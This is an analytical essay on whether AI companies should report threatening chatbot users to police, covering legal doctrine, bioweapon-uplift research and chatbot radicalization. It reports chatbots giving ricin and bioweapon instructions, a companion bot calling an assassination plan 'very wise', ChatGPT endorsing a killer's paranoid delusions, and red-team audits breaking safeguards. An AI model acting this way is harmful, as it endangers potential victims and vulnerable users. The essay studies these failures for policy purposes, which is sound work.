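An average false-flag rate can hide large differences between groups. Maarten Sap and colleagues, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), found that software trained on common datasets was up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with other tweets. Software that detects threats may not share this fault, and today's models understand context much better than those of 2019. But if a detector wrongly flags one group twice as often as others, that group will get needless police visits at twice the rate unless reviewers correct the error.

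People with some mental illnesses could suffer the same way. A common form of obsessive-compulsive disorder involves unwanted thoughts of hurting someone, often a loved one. A new mother with the condition might ask a chatbot every night whether she is going to stab her baby. A reviewer who doesn't recognize the disorder could easily mistake this for fixation, one of the warning behaviours that threat assessors look for. Clinicians generally do not consider such thoughts a sign of danger.

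In some countries the police are more dangerous than the users who would be reported to them. In 2004 Yahoo's Hong Kong business gave Chinese authorities information that helped them identify Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed a summary of government censorship instructions to a website abroad. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Yahoo was answering a legal demand rather than making a referral, but a company that volunteers information to an abusive government can do the same harm.

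The messages need not be political. A man in a country that criminalizes homosexuality might tell a chatbot that he wants to kill the relative who is blackmailing him over a boyfriend. The company would have to reveal the relationship to explain the threat to the police. It could refuse to deal with some police forces, but that would leave the relative without a warning. OpenAI has not promised to publish its referrals by country, Rijo notes, so outsiders may not learn which forces it refuses to deal with.

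### When a company becomes an agent of the state

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, and officers usually need a warrant to read private messages. The amendment does not restrict a private company that searches its own service and voluntarily reports what it finds to the government. But if the government makes the company search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent.

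Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told the *New York Times* that a reporting duty could turn the investigations companies already do into unconstitutional searches. "It would make things potentially worse," he said. If he is right, a judge could exclude the reported messages from a trial, along with any evidence the police found because of them, and some attackers could go free.

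The main precedent is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that drug tests by private railways counted as government searches. This included tests that federal rules authorized but did not require, because the government had encouraged them and wanted to share the results. Government pressure short of a command can therefore be enough to make a private company's search a government search. The Court still upheld the tests as reasonable without a warrant.

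Congress avoided much of this problem with child sexual abuse material. Companies must report the material they know of, but the statute expressly does not require them to look for it. Appeals courts have relied on that distinction in treating companies' scanning as private. The government's side of the process still has limits. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was a government entity or agent, so it conducted a search when it opened a user's email and its attachments.

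A law requiring companies to report threats they had already found would therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge, while one requiring them to scan every conversation would be much more likely to be struck down. The bank comparison doesn't resolve this, because although the Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no constitutional expectation of privacy in their bank records, courts have protected the contents of emails more strongly. Chats with a confidant resemble emails more than bank statements.

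Police can sometimes act without a warrant in an emergency, for instance to protect someone from imminent injury. An attack planned for next autumn usually leaves time to ask a judge for one. Cases reported earlier are therefore less likely to fall under the emergency exception, and the Constitution sets stricter requirements outside it.

### What civil-liberties groups want, and the reply

The law professor Michael Geist opposes lower reporting standards. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he argues that they would presumably extend to emails, texts and stored documents, since almost everything people write now passes through some company. He would first require companies to disclose their reporting criteria and publish how many reports they make to the authorities each year. If the criteria proved too strict, governments could then develop uniform ones, which leaves more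 room for an earlier threshold than his title suggests.

American privacy advocates have focused on when the government may compel companies to hand over data. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), model legislation drafted for three groups including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, would bar governments from compelling access to chat logs without a wiretap warrant, which is harder to get than an ordinary search warrant. The bill's summary describes a broader rule that would stop companies from giving police access without a warrant, but the draft text restricts only compulsion. It would therefore not prevent voluntary referrals, but it would conflict with a law that forced companies to hand over chats.

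A stronger objection comes from the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (JCCF), a Canadian legal advocacy group. JCCF's *The danger of government-controlled Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that government responses to Tumbler Ridge may breach the Canadian right against unreasonable search. Its vice-president, Luke Neilson, argues against Bill C-34 in an *Epoch Times* article. He expects companies to monitor more and send doubtful cases to the police because the bill combines vague duties with penalties of up to 3% of global revenue. The risk is real, but the clause on police referrals is milder than he implies. Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* quotes the clause as requiring companies to disclose their criteria for notifying the police, "if any", so a company could comply with it without reporting anyone.

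Some supporters of regulation share part of the worry. Owen and Hayes, who want Canada's online-harms law to cover chatbots, caution against putting reporting first. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarizes a proposal to keep imminence as a condition for referrals to the government but let companies act earlier in other ways.

Supporters of earlier reporting answer that someone with more information should judge the threat. Marple says this is a job for the police, not company employees. The Canadian Press (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, supports a national threshold that would require companies to report people plotting violence. According to an article republished by AM 590 The Answer, an American radio station, a duty to act is easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists because companies owe their users much weaker confidentiality.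 Their legal duty is weaker, but users who confide in a chatbot may expect more privacy than the law gives them.

The Canadian business site The Logic (2026) surveyed its subscribers and found that 77% supported requiring chatbot companies to report suspected imminent violence. This result cannot show public support for earlier reporting, because the question was about imminent violence and subscribers to a business site aren't typical Canadians.

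The most persuasive reply is that OpenAI already scans conversations and has people read the alarming ones. In the Tumbler Ridge case, its software had flagged the account and employees had debated it. By then, much of the loss of privacy had already happened. Dropping the imminence condition for such cases would not require the company to scan more messages. It would still lead to more police visits, and users would hold back more once they heard about them. But the objections to mass surveillance and compelled searches apply mainly to laws that would make companies search more, and much less to a company's decision whether to report someone it has already investigated.

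Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian law professor who thinks a legal duty to report should be considered, told The Canadian Press that it is "really hard to write this appropriately without all kinds of knock-on effects". *Closing the Reporting Gap* acknowledges that a mandatory law might not resolve a case like Tumbler Ridge, where it was unclear whether there was a credible threat of imminent harm. A law that kept the imminence condition could have many of the drawbacks of compulsory reporting and still not cover the case that prompted it.

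## Help with biological weapons

More false alarms are acceptable when a single attack could kill many thousands of people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that biology was "by far the area I'm most worried about", according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Biological weapons take a long time to make, so an AI system could help most when an attack is still far off. An imminence threshold for every response would therefore be useless, but AI companies don't apply one to most of their safeguards against biological misuse. It is unclear whether they apply one even when deciding whom to report.

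### Why biological weapons take so long

Someone who wants to shoot people can buy a working rifle, but someone who wants to spread a disease has to obtain the right organism, grow it, keep it dangerous and find a way to expose people to it. Any of these steps can fail, and a person who can't safely test the result may not know that one has failed.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, began trying to make biological weapons in 1990. It had scientists with doctorates, and *Bioweapons*, an online research summary, puts its budget at $1 billion, though that was probably the cult's total wealth rather than its weapons spending. Members released what they hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax around Tokyo several times, apparently without killing anyone. In the summer of 1993, neighbours of one of the cult's buildings complained about a foul smell, but members refused to let local officials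 in to inspect it. The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

These failures show how hard the biological work was, even for a rich group that the police left alone. They are less reassuring about the future, because a capable AI system might have told the cult what it was doing wrong. The case also shows how long authorities can have to intervene. The cult pursued weapons for about five years, and nearly two years passed between the neighbours' complaints and the subway attack.

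### Safeguards that don't wait

The earliest safeguard is the capability threshold, which applies before a model has any users. In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected its coming models to reach "High" biological capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) commits the company to not releasing such a model until it is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risk. The company rejected waiting to see whether an attack happened before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

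Anthropic has a similar system of safety levels. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), whose protections include measures to stop the model from helping with certain weapons tasks. Anthropic called this a precaution, prompted by the model's better performance in its tests.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse openly harmful requests and to answer ambiguous ones in general terms, without the detail a novice would need. Once a model is in use, a separate program called a classifier monitors conversations and blocks answers that seem unsafe. A block also triggers an automated review, and people look at the case when needed. OpenAI can then suspend the account.

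Anthropic combines similar measures for its ASL-3 models. One of its risk reports lists real-time classifiers, monitoring after the fact, access controls, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and threat intelligence. The threat intelligence team investigates suspicious activity, tries to identify who is behind it and bans the accounts, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*.

All of this inconveniences biologists, because details that could help an attacker often also help someone developing a vaccine. Vetted access is meant to reduce that inconvenience. A company checks a researcher or institution in advance, then gives them a more helpful model than the public gets. OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, in April 2026, according to its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). It also sponsors access for trusted developers working on epidemic preparedness,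 according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

Companies that make DNA to order can provide another safeguard by comparing orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. An order is much better evidence of intent than a question, since it costs money and includes a delivery address, and it still usually comes long before any attack. Leaders of the AI industry have asked the US Congress to make this screening compulsory, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026).

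Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* describes a study in *Science* in which researchers found that AI tools could generate thousands of variant sequences for dangerous agents that some DNA screening systems missed. The researchers also proposed improvements. Screening doesn't stop people from making poisons that don't require ordering DNA.

None of these layers requires an attack to be imminent, but each can fail. OpenAI's safety lead said that "we basically need, like, near perfection", and that human reviewers must quickly catch whatever the automated systems miss and stop the harm, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). OpenAI fell well short of this standard that summer.

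### Hundreds of users and no calls to the police

On 25 July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. Pearl (2026) summarizes the story in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. Some of the answers were simple enough for a high-school student to follow, and experts who later reviewed the conversations judged some of them "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities. CybersecAsia notes that no federal law required it to.

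OpenAI told the *Journal* that most of the queries were about poisons. It also said that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, and that it reports queries like these to the police when it considers them credible, real-world dangers.

The first failure in this account is that ChatGPT answered. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the *Journal* also reported that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. OpenAI may have had good evidence for the lower rating. But if the safeguards were too weak, the company had misjudged the model's capability or the harm refusals would do, and a different rule on timing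 would not have helped.

OpenAI's reason for reporting nobody is less clear. Its June 2025 statement on biology says that "in egregious cases, we may notify relevant law enforcement", without requiring imminent harm. Its general rule, published two months later, did require an imminent threat. If reviewers applied the general rule to biology, almost no one working on a pathogen would have qualified for a report. If they applied the June statement, they could have reported anyone whose conduct they found egregious, a word OpenAI did not define. The company's reply to the *Journal* mentions credibility but not imminence, which is weak evidence that reviewers applied the June statement.

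So the case shows a gap in referrals, but it doesn't show that an imminence threshold caused it. Reviewers may have thought these users were merely curious, or OpenAI may have been reluctant to volunteer evidence of its own product's failures. Outsiders also can't tell whether the company has changed its practice. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI has given no breakdown of the 200-plus referrals it made in the third quarter of 2026. It is possible that none of them involved biology.

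Some of the users may have been testing ChatGPT. Pearl thinks the *Journal*'s report strongly implies real use and not an organized exercise, but real users could include a journalist or a bored teenager who wants to see what the chatbot will say. Even an expert's test can look alarming. In 2023 the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. He then put the unassembled pieces into test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting to show officials the danger, The Star reports. A reviewer who saw only his questions, and perhaps his purchases, would have had good reason to worry about him.

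In at least one case, the user stated an intent to kill. According to a South Korean newspaper article, *부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절* (김, 2026), someone asked ChatGPT early in 2026 how to make ricin, a highly toxic substance, and wrote that it was for killing their parents. ChatGPT gave detailed instructions. The Decoder writes that OpenAI reported none of the incidents, presumably including this one.

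That message might also have been a test, but it named the victims and the means. A therapist in California who heard the same thing from a patient and took it seriously would probably have to warn the parents and the police or risk being sued. The case is more like an ordinary murder threat than a plan to start an epidemic. A poisoner may need only days or weeks, so the threat could soon have become imminent, and the police would have known whom to protect. Treating all the hundreds of users as possible makers of biological weapons overstates the danger of mass death and makes some cases seem harder to judge than they were.

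### Whether AI makes the work easier

Uplift is the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from using an AI system. An accurate answer provides no uplift if the user could have found it in a textbook or can't carry it out. Researchers have found large uplift on written tasks and much less in laboratories, at least for the models of 2025.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) described long dialogues with three models from 2024 in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the think tank RAND. They concluded that the models could accurately guide a motivated user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They also argued that people overrate tacit knowledge, the practical skill supposedly learned only by doing. Their example was a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemical syntheses to build a bomb. But that example involves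 chemistry rather than biology, and a dialogue can't show whether a novice could follow the instructions in a lab.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. The 57 participants worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the participants weren't getting the full benefit of the models.

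Almost 90% of the study's participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards. They used the models through the study's own platform, which may have had fewer protections than the public products.

The largest laboratory trial gave a very different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without instruction on tasks that model virus production, using a harmless virus. The researchers had the models' safety classifiers switched off.

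Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it, so the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect at the rates they saw.

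There were some signs that AI helped. The AI group got further on average, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. They also succeeded at one basic task about six days sooner. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

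Many people took the result as evidence that hands-on skill was the bottleneck. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' transcripts and notebooks and found that flawed plans were also a problem. In one task, 56 people in the AI group had seemed to get through a planning step that required no manual skill, and only 12 of them then succeeded at the bench, an apparent success rate of 21% for the manual work. But 27 of the 56 had used a plan that could not have worked, often because the models had given bad advice. Of the 29 with workable plans, 12 succeeded, or 41%.

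The 29 may have been more capable than the others to begin with, so 41% could overstate how well the rest would have done with good advice. Even so, the reanalysis makes the trial less reassuring. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found.

AI developers' own tests mostly measure planning. In a 2025 Anthropic trial, people with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it, while a 2024 trial of an earlier model found no significant uplift, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The trials had different designs, so the increase can't be attributed to better models alone. More recently, Anthropic said it had tightened its safeguards because its current models are better able to complete complex research than last year's, according to The New York Times'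 *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

The developer Reflection tested its Beam model in a small trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the result as not statistically significant. The trial compared Beam with another AI model, Kimi K3, so it was designed to test whether releasing Beam would increase the existing risk. The difference could have been close to zero even if both models had helped the novices a great deal.

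Some scientists still doubt that a lack of advice is what stops would-be attackers. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist who used to work in a US Defense Department laboratory, told reporters that chatbots don't make biological weapons easy to build, comparing viruses to complex machines, Ynet reports. By contrast, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They and their co-authors have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which gives their judgement some weight, but it is not experimental evidence.

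Novices may be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with some university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post about the laboratory trial, argues that AI's help to experts matters more than its help to novices and will come first. AI agents can also now carry out some biological design work themselves, instead of only giving written help, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*.

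Uplift matters a great deal for capability thresholds and refusals, because withholding an answer that helps nobody achieves little, but it matters much less for referrals. If a man asks a chatbot how to start an epidemic, the request is some evidence of his intentions even if the answer was useless. Growing uplift would also leave the police less time between the first warning sign and the attack.

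### When the user is a scientist

The most detailed public cases of suspected biological misuse involve researchers. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes five such cases. According to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), a group linked to a military research institute asked Claude to help write a grant application for work that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily or cause more harm. A scientist in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude worked for weeks on adapting bird flu to spread between people. The other three cases concerned toxins and the virus family that includes smallpox.

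A grant application is about as far from an attack as a harmful project can be. The group still has to win the money, do the research and then develop a weapon, if it wants one at all. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to weaponize the research.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder that all the pathogens in the report already cause disease in some part of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Armies also study diseases to protect their own troops. Some of the researchers reached Claude through dummy accounts or intermediaries, which might indicate a secret programme or, equally, scientists who wanted the best available tool and couldn't get it legally.

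Attackers can exploit this. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated users can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Klein as saying that nobody announces "in a comic book kind of way" that they want to build a weapon to kill everybody. A referral rule that waits for such an announcement will mostly catch people who are careless, joking or unwell.

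### What to report, and to whom

Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its investigations with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It has good reason not to always name the recipients, but who should receive the intelligence varies widely.

Local police could do little with the bird flu case, because the scientist was abroad and his own government may have been paying him. An intelligence agency could do more, because it can look for the evidence that Koblentz would want, such as the scientist's publications, his institute's funding and other signs of a weapons programme. The company can tell the agency what he asked over those weeks and in what order, which the agency may not otherwise know.

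A report about someone working alone at home is better sent to a police unit that understands biology. The FBI has specialists in weapons of mass destruction at its field offices, and one of them could find out in an afternoon whether a user is a student, a novelist or someone with a laboratory in their garage, which an ordinary patrol officer probably could not do.

Other AI developers may also need to know about such requests. Gounder reports that when Claude refused to help the chikungunya group, the group took its request to a different model with weaker safeguards. The project may have gone ahead despite Claude's refusal. Anthropic could warn its competitors about the kind of request without naming the researchers, which would avoid blacklisting scientists across the industry on suspicion alone. A warning would do little if the group was using a downloaded model.

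A company's report can be useful without a date for the attack. It should include the user's requests and the model's answers, since an investigator has to know whether the user got anything dangerous from the model. It should also describe any sign that the user has moved beyond asking questions, such as buying equipment or describing results. The company should include the innocent explanations it considered and how confident it is, because an agency that sees only the alarming parts will tend to overreact.

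The best evidence may come from combining sources. An AI company sees a person's questions and a DNA supplier sees their orders, but usually neither sees both. A worrying conversation followed a month later by a suspicious order would be far stronger evidence than either alone. A public body would have to receive both reports to connect them, and it would need strict limits on how long it could keep files on people who turned out to be harmless.

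The number of reports might be manageable. If a company referred 500 people a year and a specialist spent one day on each, two or three full-time staff could handle them. A broader rule would produce many more. In one 30-day search of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That rate would amount to more than 400 a year from this one group of users at a single company. Reporting all of them would mean investigating many people who are doing legitimate research.

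The scale of the possible harm can justify reporting a user even when an attack is very unlikely. Suppose one in 10,000 of the people a company bans for asking about pathogens would go on to kill 10,000 people. Each banned user then accounts for one expected death. If an interview had a one-in-ten chance of stopping a real attacker, each interview would save a tenth of a life on average. Most people would accept many unnecessary interviews to save lives at that rate.

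However, both numbers are invented, and by this reasoning a large enough imagined disaster would justify reporting every microbiology student. The U.S. Supreme Court used much the same reasoning when it upheld the Communist leaders' convictions in 1951. An interview is much milder than prison, but a company should still have some specific evidence about the person before it asks for one.

No American law currently specifies where companies must draw this line for biology. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing its five cases but called it bad news that such efforts are voluntary. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days, according to CybersecAsia. The bill could well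 cover a model that gives accurate instructions for a weapon, but it is much less clear that it would cover a scientist whose request the model refused.

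## Radicalization through chatbots

The worry about radicalization is that months of conversation with a chatbot could help turn a harmless person into a dangerous one, whereas people who plan a shooting or try to culture a pathogen already mean harm when they open a chatbot. An imminence threshold for referrals would not be met during most of the radicalization process. But much of that process is a change in beliefs, and holding a belief is rarely a crime.

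### Extreme belief and violence

A study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that researches extremism, defines radicalization as a process in which people adopt extremist ideologies or conspiracy theories and increasingly build their identity around them (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, 2026). In some cases they also come to support violence. *Lessons for Prevent* (David Anderson, 2025), a review of Britain's programme for stopping people from becoming terrorists, defines it more narrowly, as a process tending towards the use of terrorist violence or support for it.

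Suppose a man becomes convinced that a hidden elite is replacing Europe's population with migrants, and often argues about it online. He has radicalized under ISD's definition, but not under Anderson's unless he is also moving towards violence.

Anderson points out that someone can believe the Great Replacement theory, or want to re-establish an Islamic caliphate, and still refuse to hurt anyone. Some countries punish some expressions of such beliefs. Germany outlaws Holocaust denial, and Britain criminalizes inviting support for a banned terrorist group. The United States protects nearly all such speech, short of threats or incitement to imminent crime. But no democracy could treat everyone with an extreme opinion as a potential attacker, because far too many people hold one. In a 2022 poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC, about one in three American adults agreed that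 a group of people was trying to replace native-born Americans with immigrants for electoral gain.

### How a chatbot might radicalize someone

The proposed mechanism starts with private, repeated conversation. For example, a lonely man might talk to a chatbot every night about his divorce, which he blames on feminism. The chatbot agrees with him, or at least doesn't argue. He comes to trust it more than the friends who tell him he is being unfair. Eventually he asks what he could do about the women he thinks ruined his life, and then how to do it.

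People are known to use chatbots in this private, repeated way. More than 100 services now offer AI companions designed for emotional conversation, and many people treat ordinary chatbots as companions too. It is less clear whether privacy makes matters worse. Dukić and colleagues argue that nobody in a one-to-one chat interrupts or disagrees, as other people might in public. But if the man would otherwise spend his nights on a forum full of people who hate women, the chatbot could easily be the more moderate influence.

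There is good evidence that chatbots agree too readily. Dukić and colleagues cite a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT responded affirmatively to users ten times as often as it responded critically. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model so agreeable that it validated users' anger and doubts. Most of this agreement is presumably harmless, though, since few people ask ChatGPT about extremist ideas such as the Great Replacement.

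Evidence that agreement builds trust comes mainly from short experiments. Attackers have asked chatbots practical questions, and chatbots have often answered. But nobody has shown that the earlier steps lead to the practical questions. Someone who already wants to kill people might ask the same questions the first day he uses a chatbot.

### What the documented chats show

In May 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, after preparing for the attack with ChatGPT for months. All three girls survived. Just before the attack, he emailed a newspaper a manifesto that showed he had deliberately targeted girls, according to Baumgartner (2025) in *AI at the Centre*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1489* separates two kinds of evidence about his use of AI. News reports on the day of the attack said the manifesto claimed he had used ChatGPT in his planning,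 and later court reporting described what police had found.

The police evidence is more useful. Yle's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder* reports that the attacker asked about stabbing the neck and heart, mass killings, police procedures, manifestos and how to conceal evidence. The court convicted him but imposed no punishment because a psychiatric evaluation had found that he did not understand his actions or their consequences. The health authorities ordered him into involuntary treatment.

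The case is weak evidence that a chatbot radicalized him. The published accounts describe him asking for information, but none describes a chatbot encouraging his hatred of girls, and a list of searches doesn't show where that hatred came from. A refusal could have denied him some of the information, and a referral could have alerted the police to his plans.

In the Windsor Castle case, by contrast, the chatbot offered encouragement more than information. On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, got into the castle grounds with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with an AI "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika. When he told it that his purpose was to assassinate her, it replied that this was "very wise".

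The timing makes it doubtful that this is the model case of radicalization by chatbot that Dukić and colleagues describe, in which a prolonged relationship and constant affirmation turned a fantasy into a belief system. Chail joined Replika on 2 December, little more than three weeks before he went to the castle. Prosecutors said he had earlier applied to join the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards to get close to the royal family. The judge, who sentenced him to nine years, found that he had had homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic.

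The chatbot probably didn't give Chail the idea, but it may well have strengthened his resolve, since it praised a seriously ill teenager's plan in the weeks before he acted. It is impossible to know whether he would have stayed at home without it. The case is also a poor argument against imminence thresholds, because his messages described an intended killing that was at most a few weeks away. Even a fairly strict rule could have allowed a referral if somebody had been reading them.

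The clearest record of a chatbot agreeing with a user who then became violent involves paranoia, not extremism. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut. Videos he had posted online of his conversations with ChatGPT show the chatbot repeatedly endorsing, over months, his delusion that people were plotting against him. That delusion seems to have been part of his reason for killing. He had a long history of mental health problems, so the chats don't prove that he would have recovered without the chatbot.

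### Tests with simulated users

Researchers can't ethically try to radicalize real people, so they usually play the user themselves. For the ISD study, two analysts tested ten chatbots on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. On each topic, each analyst had three conversations with every chatbot, posing first as a curious user, then as one already convinced, and then as one looking for a way to act. That made 180 conversations of ten responses each, and the analysts scored every response from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

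Most of the mainstream chatbots did fairly well. Of their 1,620 responses, 54 (one in 30) scored 4 or higher, and none of those came from ChatGPT or Claude. Arya, a chatbot from the fringe social network Gab, scored 4 or higher on 162 of its 180 responses. A user who wants a chatbot to confirm his prejudices can choose Arya, and better safeguards at OpenAI or Google will not affect him.

Excluding Arya, the average score rose from 1.6 on the first turn to 2.1 on the tenth. Nomi, a companion chatbot, rose the most, from 1.4 to 2.9, and sometimes adopted views it had rejected a few messages earlier. Claude's average didn't rise, and it often recognized where a conversation was heading.

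The mainstream chatbots were also no more careful with users who wanted to act than with users who were only curious. They averaged 1.8 with curious users, 1.6 with convinced users and 1.7 with those who wanted to act. None of the ten chatbots, including Arya, encouraged violence, but nine of the mainstream chatbots' responses to users who wanted to act were vague or permissive about it.

The study's design may have exaggerated two of these results. Companions averaged 2.0 and general-purpose chatbots 1.5, but the researchers had set up the companions' characters to be "edgy" and "judgement-free", which may have made them less cautious. After the first two prompts, the analysts could improvise, and they pressed harder where they found a weakness, so the rise over ten turns could partly reflect tougher questions. The scores rate only what the chatbots said, and since no real users took part,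 the study didn't measure how the responses affected people.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots and found that most gave practical help to users interested in violence. The test covered 720 responses, and OpenAI objected to the method. Such a test is difficult to score because some of the information counted as help, such as a campus map, may be easy to find elsewhere. But a request for a campus map is more concerning when the person has just been talking about school violence, and a chatbot that has the whole conversation should be able to take that into account.

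In the Canadian audit by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, researchers deliberately tried to break the chatbots' safeguards, so their overall success rate of 35% is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see. The comparisons between products are more informative. The researchers got harmful content in 67% of attempts on Gemini's consumer app, 38% on ChatGPT's and 5% on Meta AI's. They got it in only 2% of attempts on a small Claude model, which they tested through Anthropic's developer interface. If some companies can get the rate this low, the others could probably do much better. These figures combine six kinds of harm, including encouraging children to harm themselves, so none of them is a rate for extremist content alone.

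### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments with people show that a short conversation with a chatbot can change a firmly held belief. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. About a quarter of the believers no longer leaned towards the theory after the conversation.

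Costello and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026) that GPT-4o raised belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it lowered it, depending on which side the researchers told it to argue. OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference. Participants also trusted AI more after a conversation that promoted a conspiracy theory than after one that debunked it, which is some of the best evidence for the trust-building part of the mechanism. However, the model became much less able to promote conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, and a corrective conversation afterwards reversed the increase in belief.

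Intimacy may matter less than the proposed mechanism suggests. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring arguments to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive. Models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims, and the settings that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. If radicalization works the same way, a chatbot that makes many plausible false claims could be more dangerous than an affectionate one.

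These experiments lasted minutes, and the participants knew they were taking part in research. Months of nightly conversation could have a much larger effect, or a smaller one if people get bored or hear the other side elsewhere. More importantly, the experiments measured beliefs and political opinions, not willingness to hurt anyone. Someone can move from 40% to 60% confidence that the moon landings were fake without becoming dangerous.

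### Where a threshold could go

In the example of the divorced man, an imminence threshold would not allow a referral while he complains about feminism or when he decides that women are his enemies. It would probably not allow one when he first asks about weapons either, unless he seemed to be in a hurry. Critics are right that the threshold would miss almost the entire process.

A rule that allowed referrals based on belief would be much worse. Even if it covered only the one-third of American adults who accept the replacement claim, it would apply to more than 80 million people, almost none of whom will attack anybody. Their names would not help the police, but a government could use them as a list of its opponents. A law that forced companies to report people for their beliefs would also threaten free speech far more than a law about threats.

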